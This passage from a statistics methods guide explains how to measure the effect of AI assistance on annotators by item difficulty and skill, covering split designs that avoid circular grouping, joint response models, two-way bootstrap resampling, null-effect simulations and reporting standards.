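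The same thing could happen with an AI that helps mainly on hard items. Strong annotators already get most of the easy items right, so help with hard ones makes a large difference to their scores, while weak annotators may still fail many hard items even with the help. A model without v could make the AI look better suited to strong annotators, although the AI raises everyone's log-odds equally on any given item. Differences in effect between items can be large. In data from 24 antidepressant trials with 5,313 patients, Gilbert and colleagues found that the variation in effect between symptoms was almost as large as the average effect.

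Ignoring differences in effects between people can also bias estimates. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) uses simulations to test an item response model that assumes the same effect for everyone. The model recovered the true effect of 2 units when everyone had that effect, but its estimates were substantially biased when effects varied around an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

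To estimate u, researchers need data on the same annotators with and without AI. Riedl and Weidmann had such data and fitted a joint model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI (θ + u in the notation above). According to Riedl and Rosas, allowing for two abilities improved the model's predictions by a margin about five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that people differ in how much they gain from AI. The finding that people of lower ability gained most therefore avoids the simplest form of circular grouping, but it depends on the model's assumptions.

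A joint model makes the assumptions of the Rasch model, including a single kind of skill and independent answers, and adds several more. Skills, difficulties and effects must roughly follow the bell curves the model specifies, and an annotator's skill must not change between the two arms except through the AI. Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses violate the basic formula. If strong annotators fail some items only because the keys are wrong, the model may misestimate both the difficulty of those items and the AI's effect on them.

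Fixed attributes can help when each item has few answers. The model in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's work on task length, predicts each task's difficulty partly from how long it takes people and which task family it belongs to. A human-AI study could similarly use a question's subject and length to help predict its difficulty.

For data that already exist, repeated splits are better for the main result than a joint model because they need fewer assumptions. A joint model is useful as a second analysis. If the two results disagree after researchers put them on the same scale, one of the model's assumptions may be wrong.

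### When items and annotators overlap

In many studies, each annotator answers many items and many annotators answer each item. Researchers who want to group both items by difficulty and annotators by skill then have to form both groupings without the answers they use to measure effects. They can do this by dividing the annotators at random into halves A and B, and the items into halves 1 and 2.

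| | Items 1 | Items 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators A | Not used in this round | Unassisted answers set the bands for items 2 |
| Annotators B | Unassisted answers set the skill groups for annotators B | All answers measure the effect |

The researchers measure the effect in the bottom right quarter, where annotators B work on items 2. They judge how hard those items are from other people's answers, and how skilled those annotators are from their answers to other items. They then rotate the roles until they have measured the effect in each quarter once, repeat the process with new random halves, and average the results.

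This method works only if every annotator answers some items without AI. If each person works in just one arm, the people with AI have no unassisted answers to group them by, so researchers need an earlier test. The method also takes a lot of data, because each skill score comes from half of an annotator's unassisted answers. When there are too few of these answers, grouping either the items or the annotators is better than grouping both.

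### Calculating the uncertainty

Answers from the same annotator or to the same item tend to be similar, so 4,000 of them contain less information than 4,000 independent answers. For example, if annotators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average accuracy of 20 annotators estimates the average for annotators in general with a standard error of at least 1.8 points, however many items they answer.

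Researchers can allow for both kinds of resemblance by resampling annotators and items, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new list of annotators at random from the original list, with the same length. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw a new list of items in the same way.
3. Count each answer as many times as its annotator appears multiplied by the number of times its item appears. An answer from someone drawn twice to an item drawn three times counts six times.
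4. Repeat the whole analysis on these answers, including the splits, the grouping and the averaging.
5. Do this 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates is the confidence interval.

The fourth step has to include the grouping because the groups are uncertain. Abadie and colleagues note that researchers who group people by predicted results have usually ignored this source of error.

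Resampling can also accidentally reintroduce circular grouping. If an annotator appears twice in the resampled list and one copy lands in each half of a split, the researchers end up using the same answers to set the bands and to measure the effect. To prevent this, all copies of an annotator have to stay in the same half, and so do all copies of an item when the researchers split by item.

For a regression, a simpler option is to use standard errors that allow for correlation between answers from the same annotator and between answers to the same item. Yu and colleagues did this with radiologists and patient cases. These standard errors work best with many annotators and many items, so they are not a good choice for a study with five annotators. Resampling doesn't solve that problem either, because five people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general.

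### Simulating a study with no effect

Any research team can check its analysis before collecting data by inventing a study in which the AI does nothing:

1. Choose realistic numbers of items, annotators and answers, and a realistic spread of difficulty and skill, for example from a pilot study.
2. Give each annotator the same chance of answering an item correctly with and without AI, and let the computer draw the answers at random.
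3. Run the complete planned analysis, including any rules for removing annotators or items.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record the estimated effect in each group and whether it was statistically significant.

The average effect in every group should be close to zero, and about 5% of the results should be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 repetitions, a rate from 3.6% to 6.4% is compatible with that. If the researchers in the worked example had tried their original plan on 1,000 items, they would have seen an average gain of 17.3 points in the hard band, and nearly every simulated study would have produced a significant result. With the split, the average gain would have been zero.

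Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest that reviewers ask for a simulation when they suspect circular analysis. For a finished study like the worked example, a quick version needs no assumptions about difficulty. The analyst randomly shuffles the labels "with AI" and "without AI" among the eight answers to each item and reruns the analysis. Shuffling removes any real effect, so any effect that remains on average over many shuffles comes from the method. If each annotator answered many items in a single arm, the analyst should shuffle the labels among annotators instead of among answers.

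A simulation in which the AI has no effect can't reveal errors that arise only when the AI does have an effect, such as those from grouping annotators by scores the AI has already improved or grouping items by difficulty using pooled answers from both arms. Researchers should therefore run two more simulations, one in which the AI helps equally everywhere and one in which it helps more with some items or people, and check whether the analysis recovers the effects they put in.

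The simulated answers should also have the faults the researchers expect in the real ones. If the real experts confer or some of the real answer keys are wrong, a simulation that assumes independent experts and perfect keys can make a poor analysis look sound.

### What to report

Readers can judge a result by difficulty or skill only if they know how the researchers formed the groups. A report should give:

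- **Who set the bands or skill groups:** how the researchers chose these people, whether they had AI help, and whether any of their answers also count towards the measured effect.
- **Ratings per item and arm:** the number of answers behind each band and each success rate, as well as the number of items and annotators in each group.
- **Cut points:** where they are, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the results. Someone who tries several cut points can pick the one that luck favours.
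- **Results on both scales:** the success rates with and without AI, and the effect in percentage points and in log-odds, with confidence intervals, since the choice of scale can change which group appears to gain more.
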